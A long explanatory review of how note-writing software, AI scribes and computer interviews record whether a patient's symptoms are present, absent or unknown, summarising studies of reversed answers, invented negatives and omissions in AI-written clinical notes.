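| Palpitations | The doctor's question, "no", and later "my heart did race on the stairs" | Present | Present |

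The rules mark a symptom as present when the doctor has only asked about it, and they ignore the patient's "no" because no condition appears beside it. They get palpitations right only by accident, because they take "present" from the doctor's question and not from the remark about the stairs.

Software for conversations therefore has to do several things that software for notes can skip. It has to connect a reply to the question before it, decide how much of a list the reply covers, and recognise that a racing heart is what the doctor meant by palpitations. It also has to combine statements made at different times. Keeping only the latest statement works for the palpitations, but not for a patient who says, "I had chest pain yesterday," and later, "No, no pain now." Both statements are true, and a record of only the second would omit the reason for the visit. The software needs to store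 the time each answer refers to, as well as when the patient gave it.

### How conversation systems developed

Before large language models, researchers built separate components for these tasks. For *Dr. Summarize*, Joshi, Katariya and colleagues (2020) split text conversations from a telemedicine service into short pieces, starting a new piece at each of the doctor's questions so that the question stayed with its answer. Doctors summarized the pieces, and the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the summaries.

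The basic network wrote a summary one word at a time, copying each word from the conversation or choosing it from its own vocabulary. It sometimes reversed answers. One patient who was asked about chest pain while coughing replied, "yes and breathing", and the summary read "no chest pain while coughing". Another patient had taken no medication, but the summary recorded that they had.

Joshi and colleagues added a third choice, a special marker for "no". The doctors had put this marker in front of every negated statement in their summaries, so the network could learn when to negate separately from learning which words to write. The probability that the next word is *w* became

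P(*w*) = *p*(generate) × P(*w* in the vocabulary) + *p*(copy) × P(*w* in the conversation) + *p*(negate) × P(*w* is the marker)

The three *p* values add up to 1, and the network recalculates them for each word. If *p*(negate) is close to 1, the marker comes next.

The F1 score for negation rose from 70.1 to 76.9 out of 100, and reached 81.5 when the researchers also trained the network to pay more attention to words such as "nope" and "not". Two doctors who compared summaries preferred a version with the negation components about as often as the basic network (26.9% of cases against 25.7%). The negation components made the sentences clumsier, which may have cancelled out the gain in accuracy. The test set had only 167 pieces, so a small difference in quality would have been hard to detect.

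Splitting the conversation into pieces pairs each question with its answer, but a correction can end up in a different piece from the answer it corrects. A system that summarised each piece separately would write "no palpitations" for one and "heart raced on the stairs" for another, and leave the reader to reconcile them.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *KNSE*, treated determining a symptom's status as a problem of logical inference. Their system takes five consecutive utterances from a conversation and a test statement such as "The patient has a cough", then decides whether the utterances imply the statement, contradict it, or do neither. These results become positive, negative and unknown, the three labels Du and colleagues used for their 2019 collection of medical conversations. The system also receives a short description of the symptom written by ChatGPT, which helps it recognise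 the symptom in everyday language.

On 2,067 Chinese consultations, its F1 scores were 89.6 for positive symptoms, 76.5 for negative ones and 74.2 for unknown ones. For symptoms that did not appear in the training data, they fell to 83.4, 69.8 and 66.5. The scores of an earlier system that Chen and colleagues tested in the same way fell much further, to 56.6 in the unknown category. Performance on unseen symptoms matters because no training set covers every symptom a patient might mention.

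Those scores apply when the system is given the symptoms that came up. When it also had to find them, its overall F1 was 83.6 for groups of five utterances and 76.8 for whole conversations. Whole conversations are a stricter test because the system has to get the final status right after all corrections and repetitions.

If nobody mentions sweating, the conversation neither implies nor contradicts "The patient has sweating", so inference could correctly label the symptom unknown, which NegEx cannot do. But Chen and colleagues' system writes test statements only for symptoms that someone has mentioned, so it never handles this case. To use it for clinical histories, a developer would need to add statements for the symptoms that matter and train it on conversations in which some of them never come up. The developer would also need to split "neither" into cases where nobody asked and cases where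 the patient was unsure.

More recent results suggest that language models do the inference step well but are less good at finding the items. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks involving real clinical text. Without examples to follow, the best scores were 87.6 out of 100 for inference and 31.8 for finding medical events and their details, such as when they happened. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because finding an event requires getting several things right at once. *A Benchmark for Automatic Medical Consultation System* (2022) also treats recognising medical terms and labelling symptoms as separate tasks.

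The best average score across all 87 tasks was 44.8 without examples and 55.5 with five examples. The average includes tasks such as assigning billing codes, which the models did very badly, so it is a poor guide to how well they handle symptoms. Examples helped 91 of the 95 models, so a developer who wants a model to distinguish "unknown" from "absent" should probably show it a few consultations labelled that way, as well as defining the terms.

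### A second look at the unknowns

Nair, Schumacher and Kannan (2023), in *Generating medically-accurate summaries of patient-provider dialogue*, divided the work into several requests to GPT-3, an early large language model. Their system, MEDSUM-ENT, first lists the symptoms and conditions in the patient's opening message, with a status for each. It does the same for each question and reply, and merges the lists. It then gives the model the whole conversation and the merged lists, with instructions to remove from the unknown list anything settled elsewhere in the conversation. Finally, the model writes a summary with separate sections for positives, negatives and unknowns.

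The second pass exists because a single question and reply may not settle a status. In an example from the instructions, cough is on both the positive and unknown lists, and fever is on both the negative and unknown lists. The model should delete cough and fever from the unknown list and keep items that are still open, such as a runny nose.

With the second pass, the F1 score for unknowns rose from 46.4 to 55.8. The score for positives stayed at about 72, and the score for negatives rose slightly, from 69.4 to 70.9. One sentence in the paper assigns the figures for unknowns to the wrong versions, but the table of results is clear. The improvement may be partly chance. The researchers ran each version once, on 100 consultations, and used GPT-3 itself to compare the summaries with the reference standard. The six versions with the second pass scored between 42.5 and 55.8 for unknowns, depending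 on which examples the model saw, and the lowest scored below the version without it.

MEDSUM-ENT also records only some of the unknowns that a clinical history needs. The instructions limit "unknown" to symptoms the patient is unsure or hesitant about. A symptom that nobody raised does not appear on any list, so the finished summary looks the same whether the doctor forgot to ask about it or had no reason to.

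Four doctors compared 50 MEDSUM-ENT summaries with ones GPT-3 had written from a single prompt. They preferred MEDSUM-ENT's 66% of the time, but judged that 28% of its summaries contained errors that could harm the patient. The errors were often symptoms wrongly listed as absent or drug allergies left out.

In one published example, a woman with a suspected urinary infection told the doctor that her urine did not smell foul, but both summaries described her as unsure. She also said she had no pain in her side, which is worth recording because such pain can mean that the infection has reached a kidney. The single-request summary listed the pain as present, and MEDSUM-ENT's summary did not mention it.

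The service had already recorded her answer about pain in her side as "absent" in the chat. Both methods lost that status by having a model work it out again from the text. When a patient chooses an answer from a list, software should store that choice and have the model use it when writing sentences.

Current AI scribes usually give the whole transcript to one model, which is much stronger than earlier ones and can connect a question with its reply without special components. But if the system doesn't produce an intermediate list like MEDSUM-ENT's, a developer cannot easily see whether an error arose when the model assigned a condition's status or when it wrote the summary.

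### Answers that speech recognition loses

No method can assign the right status if the patient's answer is missing from the transcript. Patients often answer with sounds such as "mm-hm" for yes and "uh-uh" for no. Tran, Latif and colleagues (2023), in *“Mm-hm,” “Uh-uh”*, tested how well Google and Amazon speech-recognition services designed for medical conversations recognized these sounds.

Two students read transcripts of 36 primary care visits in Michigan aloud in a sound studio. The recordings contained 135,647 words, including 3,284 sounds of this type. Most were fillers or signs that someone was listening, but 76, or about two per visit, carried clinical information. Patients made 75 of the 76.

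Google's service recognised four of these 76 sounds correctly and Amazon's recognised one, giving error rates of 94.7% and 98.7%. Over all words, the error rates were 11.8% and 12.8%. The 76 sounds make up 0.06% of the words, so a service can look accurate overall while getting nearly every answer of this kind wrong.

The errors usually removed the sound or turned it into something meaningless, such as "hum", and none turned a yes into a no or a no into a yes. The doctor's question then has no answer in the transcript, so the correct entry is unknown. But at least 63 of the 76 sounds were "mm-hm" or "uh-huh", which normally mean yes. If the note-writing model treats an unanswered question as a no, a patient who agreed that they were allergic to penicillin will be recorded as having no allergy.

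Of the 76 sounds, 44 were replies to a statement rather than a question. A doctor might say, "My records show you had a hysterectomy," and the patient might reply "mm-hm". If the transcript includes the doctor's statement but not the reply, a model may record that the patient confirmed the operation. That would be correct here, but the transcript could look the same if the patient had said "uh-uh".

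The services tested date from November 2021, and current ones are probably better. But the test used clean studio recordings of native English speakers, while real clinics have background noise, accents and people talking over one another. The old error rates are therefore not a reliable guide to current products, but a developer can easily repeat the test by recording people answering a few questions with only these sounds.

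### Templates that allow only yes or no

Software can also record the wrong status at the last step, when it fills in a form. Suppose a template for chest pain lists the eight items from the invented consultation and accepts only "yes" or "no" for each. Five items are unknown, so a model has to guess them or break the format. The sensible guess is "no", because any given symptom is absent in most patients, and guessing "no" for all five produces the careless note from the first section.

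Such guesses are often right, which makes the fault hard to notice. If one patient in ten has each of the five items, a guess of "no" is right 90% of the time for each item. If the items are independent, all five guesses are right in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of patients, and the other 41% have at least one false negative in their notes. A reviewer who checks single entries would find 90% of the guesses correct and might conclude that the software had understood the conversation.

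A template can also force a choice between two true statements. Kocaman and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to choose "the most confident" label if more than one applied. If a patient had no chest pain on admission but developed it overnight, either label alone would omit part of the history. Separate entries with times would record both the initial absence of pain and its later onset.

A blank field has to mean the same thing throughout a system. In Kocaman and colleagues' comparison, Microsoft's service has no label for "present", so a condition that it finds and leaves unlabelled is normally one the patient has. In a form that lists every symptom in advance, a blank more naturally means that nobody established whether the patient has the symptom. A developer who copied Microsoft's output into such a form without converting the blanks would record the patient's symptoms as unknown.

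The obvious fix is to add and define a "not stated" option. For a clinical history, the model could choose between "present", "absent", "possible", "not asked", "no clear answer" and "patient does not know". The definition has to explicitly cover conditions the conversation never mentions, because a model following MEDSUM-ENT's instructions would use "unknown" only when a patient expressed doubt.

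Giving a model an option for unknown findings does not guarantee that it will use the option correctly. MEDSUM-ENT had a section for unknowns but put a clear "no" in it, and "unknown" was the lowest-scoring label in Chen and colleagues' system. A model could also choose "not stated" whenever a conversation was difficult, and doctors would then repeat questions that patients had already answered.

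These mistakes are easier to catch if the model has to quote its evidence. For every "present" or "absent", the template can require the exact words of the question and the reply. Software without a language model can then check that those words occur in the transcript and change the entry to unknown if they do not. This would catch "no sweating" in the chest-pain note, because the transcript contains no question about sweating to quote. It would not catch "no leg swelling", because the model could quote the doctor's question about three symptoms and the reply "No, no cough". But a clinician who sees that quotation beside the entry can tell that the patient needs to be asked again.

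## Reversed answers, invented negatives and dropped answers in AI-written notes

When an AI scribe gives the clinician only a finished draft, the clinician has no quotations from the consultation to check it against. Researchers who have compared such drafts with the consultations have found several kinds of error in what the drafts recorded as present, absent or unknown.

A reversed status records the opposite of the patient's answer. In the chest-pain consultation, "no palpitations" was a reversal because the patient had gone on to describe a racing heart. An invented negative records an item as absent or denied when nothing in the consultation established that. "No sweating" was invented because the doctor had never asked about it. An omission leaves out something the consultation did establish. Leaving breathlessness out of the draft would have been an omission, because the patient had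 clearly answered "no" to it.

An omission can also lead to a false negative, if the patient's answer was "yes" and a later reader takes silence to mean "no".

### Errors in three commercial scribes

The most detailed evidence on current products comes from Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*. They ran 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes and collected 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. The consultations were 57 recordings of UK doctors seeing actors, 45 simulated US outpatient visits, and 40 scenarios written by the researchers, 30 of which included planted details that scribes tend to mishandle.

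Language models did nearly all the checking. One model went through every note twelve times, looking for a particular kind of error on each of the first eleven passes and for anything else on the last. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of those 5,898, and a third settled their disagreements. That left 618 errors in 177 notes (31.3% of all notes).

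The largest group of errors, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation, the patient answered a question about allergies, but the note omitted the answer even though the doctor was prescribing a drug. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an answer about allergies that is inaudible on the recording. The scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin, which could have kept the drug from a patient having a heart attack. Some of the 111 errors did not concern whether something was present or absent, such as a paracetamol dose recorded at half its real size.

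The aspirin entry is an invented positive, but the fault is the same as in an invented negative. The software wrote a definite answer when it should have written "unknown". Scribes did this with names too. When one patient's name was inaudible, a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes marked something as unknown instead, so these cases do not show how common the fault is.

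Reversed answers formed a smaller group. Sixteen errors, all from four consultations, were false denials of swelling or redness. One patient reported inflamed knees and the doctor found both signs on examination, but the note recorded that the patient denied them. The pass that looked for reversed answers (a denial recorded as a report, or the opposite) produced 24 confirmed errors, probably including some of these 16.

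Invented negatives are harder to count. Fox and colleagues group counselling that never took place with negative history that nobody asked about, and report 20 such errors from eight consultations. They do not give separate figures, so the group could contain many invented negatives or very few. Their printed example is of counselling. The doctor asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the patient received this advice in the current visit.

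AI-written notes can also misstate where a finding came from. In ten remote consultations, two of the scribes recorded the patient's account as findings from a physical examination, which could not have taken place. "No swelling" in the examination section of a note looks like a doctor's observation, even when it is only what the patient reported.

Every error in these last three groups came from the two scribes that worked from audio. The third scribe received written transcripts. Mishearing may explain part of the difference, but the products also differ in other ways, and the study cannot separate the causes.

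### How far to trust the 31.3%

Real consultations are longer and messier than staged ones, so the share of notes with an error could be different in a clinic. The scribes also had no patient record, whereas many hospital systems would supply the patient's name and sex, and the date of the visit. Not counting invented identities and calendar dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

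The error count is inflated because several passes could find the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 errors include about 265 distinct ones. This does not affect the share of notes with errors, since each note counts once however many errors it contains.

Fox and colleagues did the study at Composo, a company that sells software for evaluating AI and could benefit from evidence that scribes need evaluating. They published their instructions to the models and all 618 errors, so others can check the work.

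Two doctors, one of them an author, reviewed samples of the candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had confirmed. They agreed with 32 of the 33 confirmed errors. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors, which suggests that the models wrongly rejected some. But the doctors accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with any flagged item.

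### How the reviewers' instructions change the count

The models rejected most candidate errors because Fox and colleagues had told them to refute a candidate wherever a defence was possible and to reject it when in doubt. Normal documentation conventions, justified clinical inferences and clinically unimportant differences did not count as errors.

To measure the effect of this instruction, the researchers gave 1,295 of the candidates, from 115 notes, to one of the same models with a more lenient instruction. It told the model to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The share of candidates upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The notes, transcripts and model settings were the same both times.

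The choice of model had a smaller effect. Under the strict instruction, the second company's model found an error in 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many as the first company's model. A hospital therefore learns little from comparing two scribes' published error rates unless the same reviewers checked both under the same instruction.

Strict review could easily excuse a wrong negative, because a reviewer might accept a routine line such as "no fever" as a convention or a reasonable inference even if nobody asked about fever. In one case, a doctor had explained that a rash that does not fade under pressure can be a sign of meningitis, and the note recorded such a rash as observed in the patient, whose own rash did fade. The models decided this was not an error, but the doctor who reviewed it independently judged it a genuine and critical one.

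### Negations in notes written by GPT-4

Error rates are much lower when counted per sentence instead of per note. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, recruited 50 doctors to compare AI-written notes with the consultation transcripts. They tested 18 set-ups, mostly different ways of instructing the model GPT-4, on 25 consultations each. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. They call these hallucinations and class 56 as negations, in which "the model output negates a clinically relevant fact".

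That definition fits a reversed status. An invented negative contradicts nothing in the consultation, so it belongs in a different class, fabrication, which has 82 sentences. The researchers counted "No other significant symptoms" as a negation because the patient had reported tiredness and feeling hot, but they counted a line about no stiffness in the joints as a fabrication because the conversation had covered only the neck.

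The 56 negations are therefore a poor count of wrong negatives. They leave out invented negatives and include statements that are not about symptoms or conditions, since most of the 56 appeared in the plan section of the note.

A rate per sentence also understates how often someone reading a whole note will meet an error. There was roughly one negation error for every eight notes and one hallucination of any type for every two or three. The average covers both good and bad set-ups, and a single bad one produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations.

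In that set-up, GPT-4 first listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. It made 25 major hallucinations (those that could change diagnosis or treatment) and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 in a set-up that wrote the note directly. The extra step can introduce errors, so systems such as MEDSUM-ENT that also extract a list first may have the same problem. Current models are much stronger than the GPT-4 version in this experiment and may handle the step better.

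Of the omissions, 16.7% were major, compared with 44% of the hallucinations. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84.

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes clinical notes. The 18 set-ups were part of the work of improving it.

### Did an "unknown" option help?

Asgari and colleagues reduced errors by rewriting the instructions. Between their third and eighth experiments, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, major omissions from 24 to 10, and minor omissions from 114 to 74. They credit structured instructions, which added a style guide and let the model mark a status as "unknown" when the transcript lacked the information.

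The experiment cannot show how much the "unknown" option contributed, because the researchers changed many things at once. They also replaced the note template, removed a warning that every decision was a matter of life or death, and added an instruction to include all the important negations the clinician had elicited. That instruction alone could explain much of the fall in omissions. With 25 notes per experiment, the fall from 4 major hallucinations to 1 could also be due to chance.

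The option was also limited to the patient's problem list, where the model could call each problem active, suspected, confirmed, past or unknown. It did not apply to symptoms or allergies, for which the model could write "not mentioned", as it could in the third experiment.

### Instructions that demand an allergy status

The improved instructions also told GPT-4 to always "document if drug allergies are present or not". This guards against an error from one consultation, in which the patient clearly said they had no allergies but the note left this out. The reviewing doctors classed the omission as major.

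But the instruction does not cover consultations in which nobody mentions allergies. Other lines in the same instructions told the model to add nothing that was not in the transcript, to write "not mentioned" where nothing was mentioned, and to leave out sections it had no information for. A model that prioritised the allergy line could write "no drug allergies" and appear to have followed it. A template that accepts only "yes" or "no" has the same problem.

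Asgari and colleagues do not report allergy entries separately, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 did this. A developer could find out by removing the allergy question from a set of transcripts and generating notes with and without the instruction. A safer wording would be "Record what the patient said about drug allergies, and write 'not asked' if nobody raised them." This wording still prompts the model to include a clear "no", and it gives the model something correct to write when there was no answer.

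### A prawn allergy recorded as "nil known"

A scribe can also record that a patient has no known allergies when the patient has reported one. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tested a scribe that uses video as well as sound. Ten pharmacists acted out interviews about a patient's medicines in pairs, with the one playing the clinician wearing camera glasses. Google's Gemini model then filled in a form from each recording. In 100 test interviews it got 2,114 of 2,160 entries right, or 98%. In one of the 46 errors, it recorded a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known".

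The form may have contributed to this error because its field was for medication allergies, so "nil known" could have been a literal answer that left out the prawn allergy. A reader who saw only "nil known" would probably conclude that the patient had no allergies. The model had already compared its draft with the recording in a second check, but it did not catch the error.

In the same study, however, Gemini usually left a gap when the recording did not contain the answer. When the researchers reran the 100 interviews with sound alone, accuracy fell to 81%. Most of the additional errors concerned the strength and form of a drug, which the pharmacists could read on the packaging but often did not say aloud. The scribe left the entry missing or unknown in 358 cases and entered something wrong in 52, compared with 10 and 36 with video.

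Leaving these gaps is right for a clinical history, although Menz and colleagues had to score them as omissions because they judged both versions against the video. Models may not do the same for allergies and symptoms. A drug strength has no usual value for a model to fill in, whereas "nil known" is the usual entry for an allergy.

### Dropped answers

Several studies have found that omissions are the most common error in AI scribes' drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher and a trainee doctor read each script aloud to two commercial scribes, which produced 44 drafts. The trainees found 127 errors in 31 of the drafts. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

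In the study by Fox and colleagues, omissions were only 23.1% of the confirmed errors. The scribes may differ from those in other studies, but the checking also differed. The strict reviewers upheld 6.1% of the omissions that the first model proposed, against 24.6% of the fabrications, because omissions are easier to defend. Of 40 rejected omissions that the researchers examined, ten were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Under this rule, an allergy mentioned in the middle of a paragraph about a cough would count as recorded, though a prescriber looking at the allergy section would miss it.

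Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied real visits. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe to help write 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. Fox and colleagues found a confirmed omission in a similar share of notes, 15.4%, but the two studies checked the notes in very different ways.

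The doctors also rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. One draft left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medicine, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Both errors were rated 4.

The doctors were volunteers who judged drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours later, so they may have missed omissions of details they had themselves forgotten. Biro and colleagues similarly note that a doctor only has to recognise a wrong statement to spot it, but has to remember what is missing to spot an omission. Fox and colleagues' independent doctor took under 90 seconds over errors that could be judged from the note and a quotation alone. The slowest item, a diagnosis missing from the note, took almost 14 minutes because the doctor had to read the whole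 transcript. Automated checkers also tend to miss omissions.

Official tests in Canada found omissions too. The Auditor General of Ontario, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), reported that evaluators noticed inaccuracies in notes from most of the scribes the province approved for doctors to buy. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), the evaluators ran two simulated consultations through 20 vendors' scribes. Seventeen scribes missed key details about the patient's mental health, 12 recorded something incorrectly, and nine made something up.

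The evaluators ran these tests while choosing which vendors to approve, and the auditor reviewed the results later. In Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), the consultant Will Falk objected that the tests were several years old and that better systems had appeared since. Two consultations are also too few to estimate how often a scribe drops an answer, but they show that a scribe could win approval despite dropping answers.

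### Why nobody knows how common invented negatives are

None of these studies has a separate category for invented negatives. The table shows where each type of error would fall in the published counts.

| Study | Reversed status | Invented negative | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 24 errors from the pass for flipped answers | Mixed with invented counselling (20 errors) | 143 errors |
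| Asgari and colleagues | Among 56 negations, most of them in the plan | Among 82 fabrications | 1,712 transcript sentences |
| Biro and colleagues | Probably among 10 "wrong outputs" | Probably among 10 "additions" | 88 errors |
| Taylor and colleagues | No clear category | Probably among 41 drafts with hallucinations | 64 drafts |
| Menz and colleagues, with video | Among 36 wrong entries, including the prawn allergy | Among the same 36 | 10 entries |

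The columns cannot be added together because the studies count different things. Reviewers who rate drafts from memory, as the doctors in Taylor and colleagues' study did, may miss invented negatives more often than other errors.

### Unsupported negatives in doctors' own notes

Long before AI scribes existed, doctors wrote down answers they had not obtained. Berdahl and colleagues (2019) had observers accompany nine trainee emergency doctors during 180 patient visits, and compared the notes with what the doctors had asked and examined. The researchers could confirm only 38.5% of the body systems documented in the review of systems and 53.2% of those documented in the physical examination. Science Codex's *Inconsistencies between electronic health record, physicians' observed behaviors* adds that the notes listed a median of 14 systems in the review, while the audio recordings confirmed a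 median of five.

An entry that the observers could not confirm may still be true. Most patients have no symptoms in most body systems, and a doctor might have seen an answer in a nurse's notes. According to *Electronic Health Records* (2019), a commentary on the study, unsupported entries were more common for items that seemed less relevant to the patient's problem, which probably limited the damage. The study covered only nine trainees, all in emergency medicine.

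Billing rules gave American doctors a reason to write such notes. Under the older rules of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, the best-paid visits required a review of at least ten body systems. Doctors could cover the systems without symptoms in one line, "all other systems negative", which also records negatives for questions they never asked.

Medicare later relaxed these requirements. From 2021, doctors would need to document only a "medically appropriate" history and examination for some office visits, according to UCLA Health's *Half of content in physicians notes may be inaccurate study finds*. The change did not at first apply to emergency departments, where Berdahl and colleagues did their study.

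An AI scribe earns no fee, so it could improve on these notes by recording only what is said, unless its model has learned from similar notes to record things that were not said.

Direct comparisons between AI scribes and clinicians give mixed results. Asgari and colleagues asked clinicians to write notes from the same kind of transcripts, and the clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) compared notes that 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote from recordings of five standard visits. Thirty raters, who did not know who wrote each note, scored the clinicians' notes higher for every visit, but they rated overall quality and did not count wrong statuses. In both comparisons the clinicians worked from a transcript or recording,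 so their notes were probably more accurate than notes written from memory in a busy clinic.

### Evidence of harm to patients

None of these studies documents a patient harmed by a wrong negative. They were not designed to find such patients, so some may still exist.

Tests with actors and scripts can show only that an error would matter if it reached a real patient. Fox and colleagues classed 13 of the 16 false denials of swelling or redness as critical, meaning the error could plausibly affect treatment or safety. A language model assigned these grades. When the two doctors graded samples of the errors, one was sometimes more severe than the model and the other sometimes less, but neither differed from it by more than one grade.

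The drafts in Taylor and colleagues' study described real patients, but the doctors rated what could happen if an error stayed in the note. They could correct the errors they rated because they had noticed them. The ratings leave out unnoticed errors, which are more dangerous. Doctors made no changes to 143 of 960 drafts for which the vendor supplied editing data. Many of those drafts may have needed none, since the doctors found no problem in about two-thirds of the drafts they rated.

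Berdahl and colleagues compared notes on real patients with what the doctors did in the room, not with what happened to the patients later. The studies of missed aortic dissections started from patients with a serious diagnosis but could not show that a wrong entry had misled anyone.

To show that a wrong negative harmed a patient, an investigator would need the signed note and evidence that a later clinician relied on it and that the correct status would have prevented the injury. The investigator would also need a recording or transcript of the consultation to show that the wrong "no" did not come from the patient.

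## Programs that question patients themselves

A program that questions patients itself can ask about sweating, whereas an AI scribe cannot make a doctor ask. If the answer is unclear, the program can ask again while the patient is still there. But it also determines which questions the patient never gets, and usually no clinician is present to notice a gap.

### The first computer interviews

In 1965 Warner Slack, a trainee neurologist at the University of Wisconsin, and colleagues programmed a small laboratory computer to take allergy histories. Slack (1998) recalls in *Cyber medicine* that the first patient was a man recovering from a heart attack, and that the first question on the screen was "Have you ever had hives?"

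In the program described in *A Computer-Based Medical-History System* (Slack, Hicks and colleagues, 1966), patients answered by pressing one of four keys, and each answer determined the next question. The computer printed the significant answers as phrases. In a study of 50 patients, its histories covered past illnesses better than the doctors' notes did but described current asthma in less detail.

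Four keys let patients give answers other than yes and no. Slack's *Cybermedicine* (2018) gives figures from a later interview for hospital staff in Boston, which offered "yes", "no", "maybe", "don't understand" and "skip it". One question asked whether the person had felt sad, discouraged or hopeless in the past month. Of 1,937 people, 811 said yes and 890 said no. The other 236 (12%) chose one of the remaining answers, mostly "maybe", where a yes/no form would have made them guess or leave the question blank.

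The next question was whether life had sometimes seemed not worth living. Only 1,011 people answered it, close to the 1,047 who had not said "no" to the first question, so the program probably skipped it for most people who had said "no". In Slack's figures, 6% answered yes, which is 106 of all 1,937 people. Of those who answered the question, 10.5% said yes. Using the 6% figure means counting everyone who did not get the question as a "no". That may be a fair guess about people who had just denied feeling sad, but some of them could have had such thoughts. The program showed support telephone numbers to people who said yes, so anyone it skipped would not have seen them.

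Patients may be more truthful with a computer about embarrassing subjects. Slack's *Patient-Computer Dialogue* cites a study in which patients in treatment for alcoholism reported drinking more to a computer than to a psychiatrist. In another, a computer interview found more HIV risk factors among potential blood donors than the Red Cross's usual questionnaire and interview.

Patients can still give false denials when a computer questions them. *Underutilization of information and knowledge in everyday medical practice* reports that three patients with diabetes answered "no" when a program asked whether they had it. They may have misread the question, pressed the wrong key or never understood the diagnosis. The program can question patients again if a measurement contradicts an answer. One of Slack's programs, for women with urinary infections, repeated selected questions to check whether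 the answers agreed.

### How a symptom checker stores an answer

Infermedica sells software that other companies build into symptom checkers. According to its developer documentation, the patient chooses "Yes", "No" or "Don't know", and the symptom checker stores the choice as present, absent or unknown. It then sends the patient's age, sex and all the answers so far to Infermedica's engine, which returns a ranking of possible conditions and the most relevant next question.

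An example request describes a 25-year-old woman with two items present and one absent. If the patient does not know the answer to a question, the item is marked unknown, while items the program has not asked about are left out. But the program records "No" as "absent" as soon as the patient presses the button. This does little harm inside the symptom checker, where all the answers come from the person using it. If the program exports the result to a hospital record, it should add that the answer came from the patient.

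A "don't know" answer should leave the probability of each condition unchanged, for the reasons given in the section on diagnosis and treatment, and the engine can then choose a different question. The developer still has to send the "unknown" entry, because without it the request is identical to the previous one and the engine would presumably suggest the same question again.

The effect on the final advice depends partly on when the interview ends. Infermedica leaves this to the developer but suggests considering the number of questions answered and the probabilities of the top conditions. A developer who counts "don't know" as an answer could end an interview after ten questions when the patient had been able to answer only four. The final ranking would then rest on four answers, and the patient could not tell unless the program listed what remained unknown. Stopping too early is a known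 problem, and in January 2025 Infermedica changed its engine to check for more specific causes before ending with a vague result such as "unspecific cough".

According to Healthily's *Choice types*, simple questions in its symptom checker accept "yes", "no" or "prefer not to say". A patient who has never had their blood pressure measured has no accurate answer to a simple question about high blood pressure, and may choose "no". With Infermedica's three buttons, a patient who would rather not discuss drug use has to choose "don't know" or lie. A checker needs both "don't know" and "prefer not to say" to record correctly why a patient answered neither "yes" nor "no".

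### Choosing the next question

One way to choose a question is to calculate how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. For a disease with probability *p*, the usual measure of uncertainty is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

It is zero when the disease is certain or ruled out, and highest, at 1, when *p* is 50%. The expected gain from asking about a finding *f* is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the answer:

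gain = H − [P(*f*) × H(if *f* is present) + P(not *f*) × H(if *f* is absent)]

In the earlier example, the disease has a 15% probability and 26% of patients have the symptom. The uncertainty is 0.61 before the question, and becomes 0.93 if the symptom is present or 0.41 if it is absent. The average after asking is 0.54, so the gain is about 0.07.

The same calculation gives a gain of zero for a penicillin allergy, because the allergy is equally common in people with and without the disease. A program that chose every question this way would never ask about allergies, although the answer could determine which drug is safe. Nor would it ask about pregnancy when pregnancy does not affect the diagnosis but does affect the choice of scan.

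The method can also choose poor questions for diagnosis because it looks only one question ahead. In *ProbMedTOD*, Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026) tested it with small language models that interviewed simulated patients. For two of the three smallest models, it improved the final diagnosis little or not at all. Their own system, which gives the language model the current probabilities and lets it choose the question, did better in six of eight comparisons.

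### Repeat, rephrase, move on or stop

A program with fixed buttons asks about one item at a time, so each answer clearly belongs to one item. A conversational language model can ask about fever, cough and leg swelling together, and if the patient replies "No, no cough", it has to decide what to do about the other two. Repeating the question helps if the patient didn't hear it or answered only part of it, while plainer words are better if the patient didn't understand. If the patient cannot know, as with the adopted patient's family history, the model should move on. It may also have to end the interview with items still unanswered.

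To decide well, the program needs a record of what it has already asked. *MeDxAgent* (2026) describes a system that keeps separate lists of present and absent symptoms, while another component looks for missing evidence to guide the next question. This is a good way to find gaps, but "I'm not sure" belongs on neither list, so a program that relied on the lists alone could keep repeating a question the patient had already tried to answer. In Saley and colleagues' system, a model likewise labels each candidate symptom as confirmed, denied or unmentioned. A further label for "asked, no clear answer" would let the program rephrase the question once, then leave the symptom unknown.

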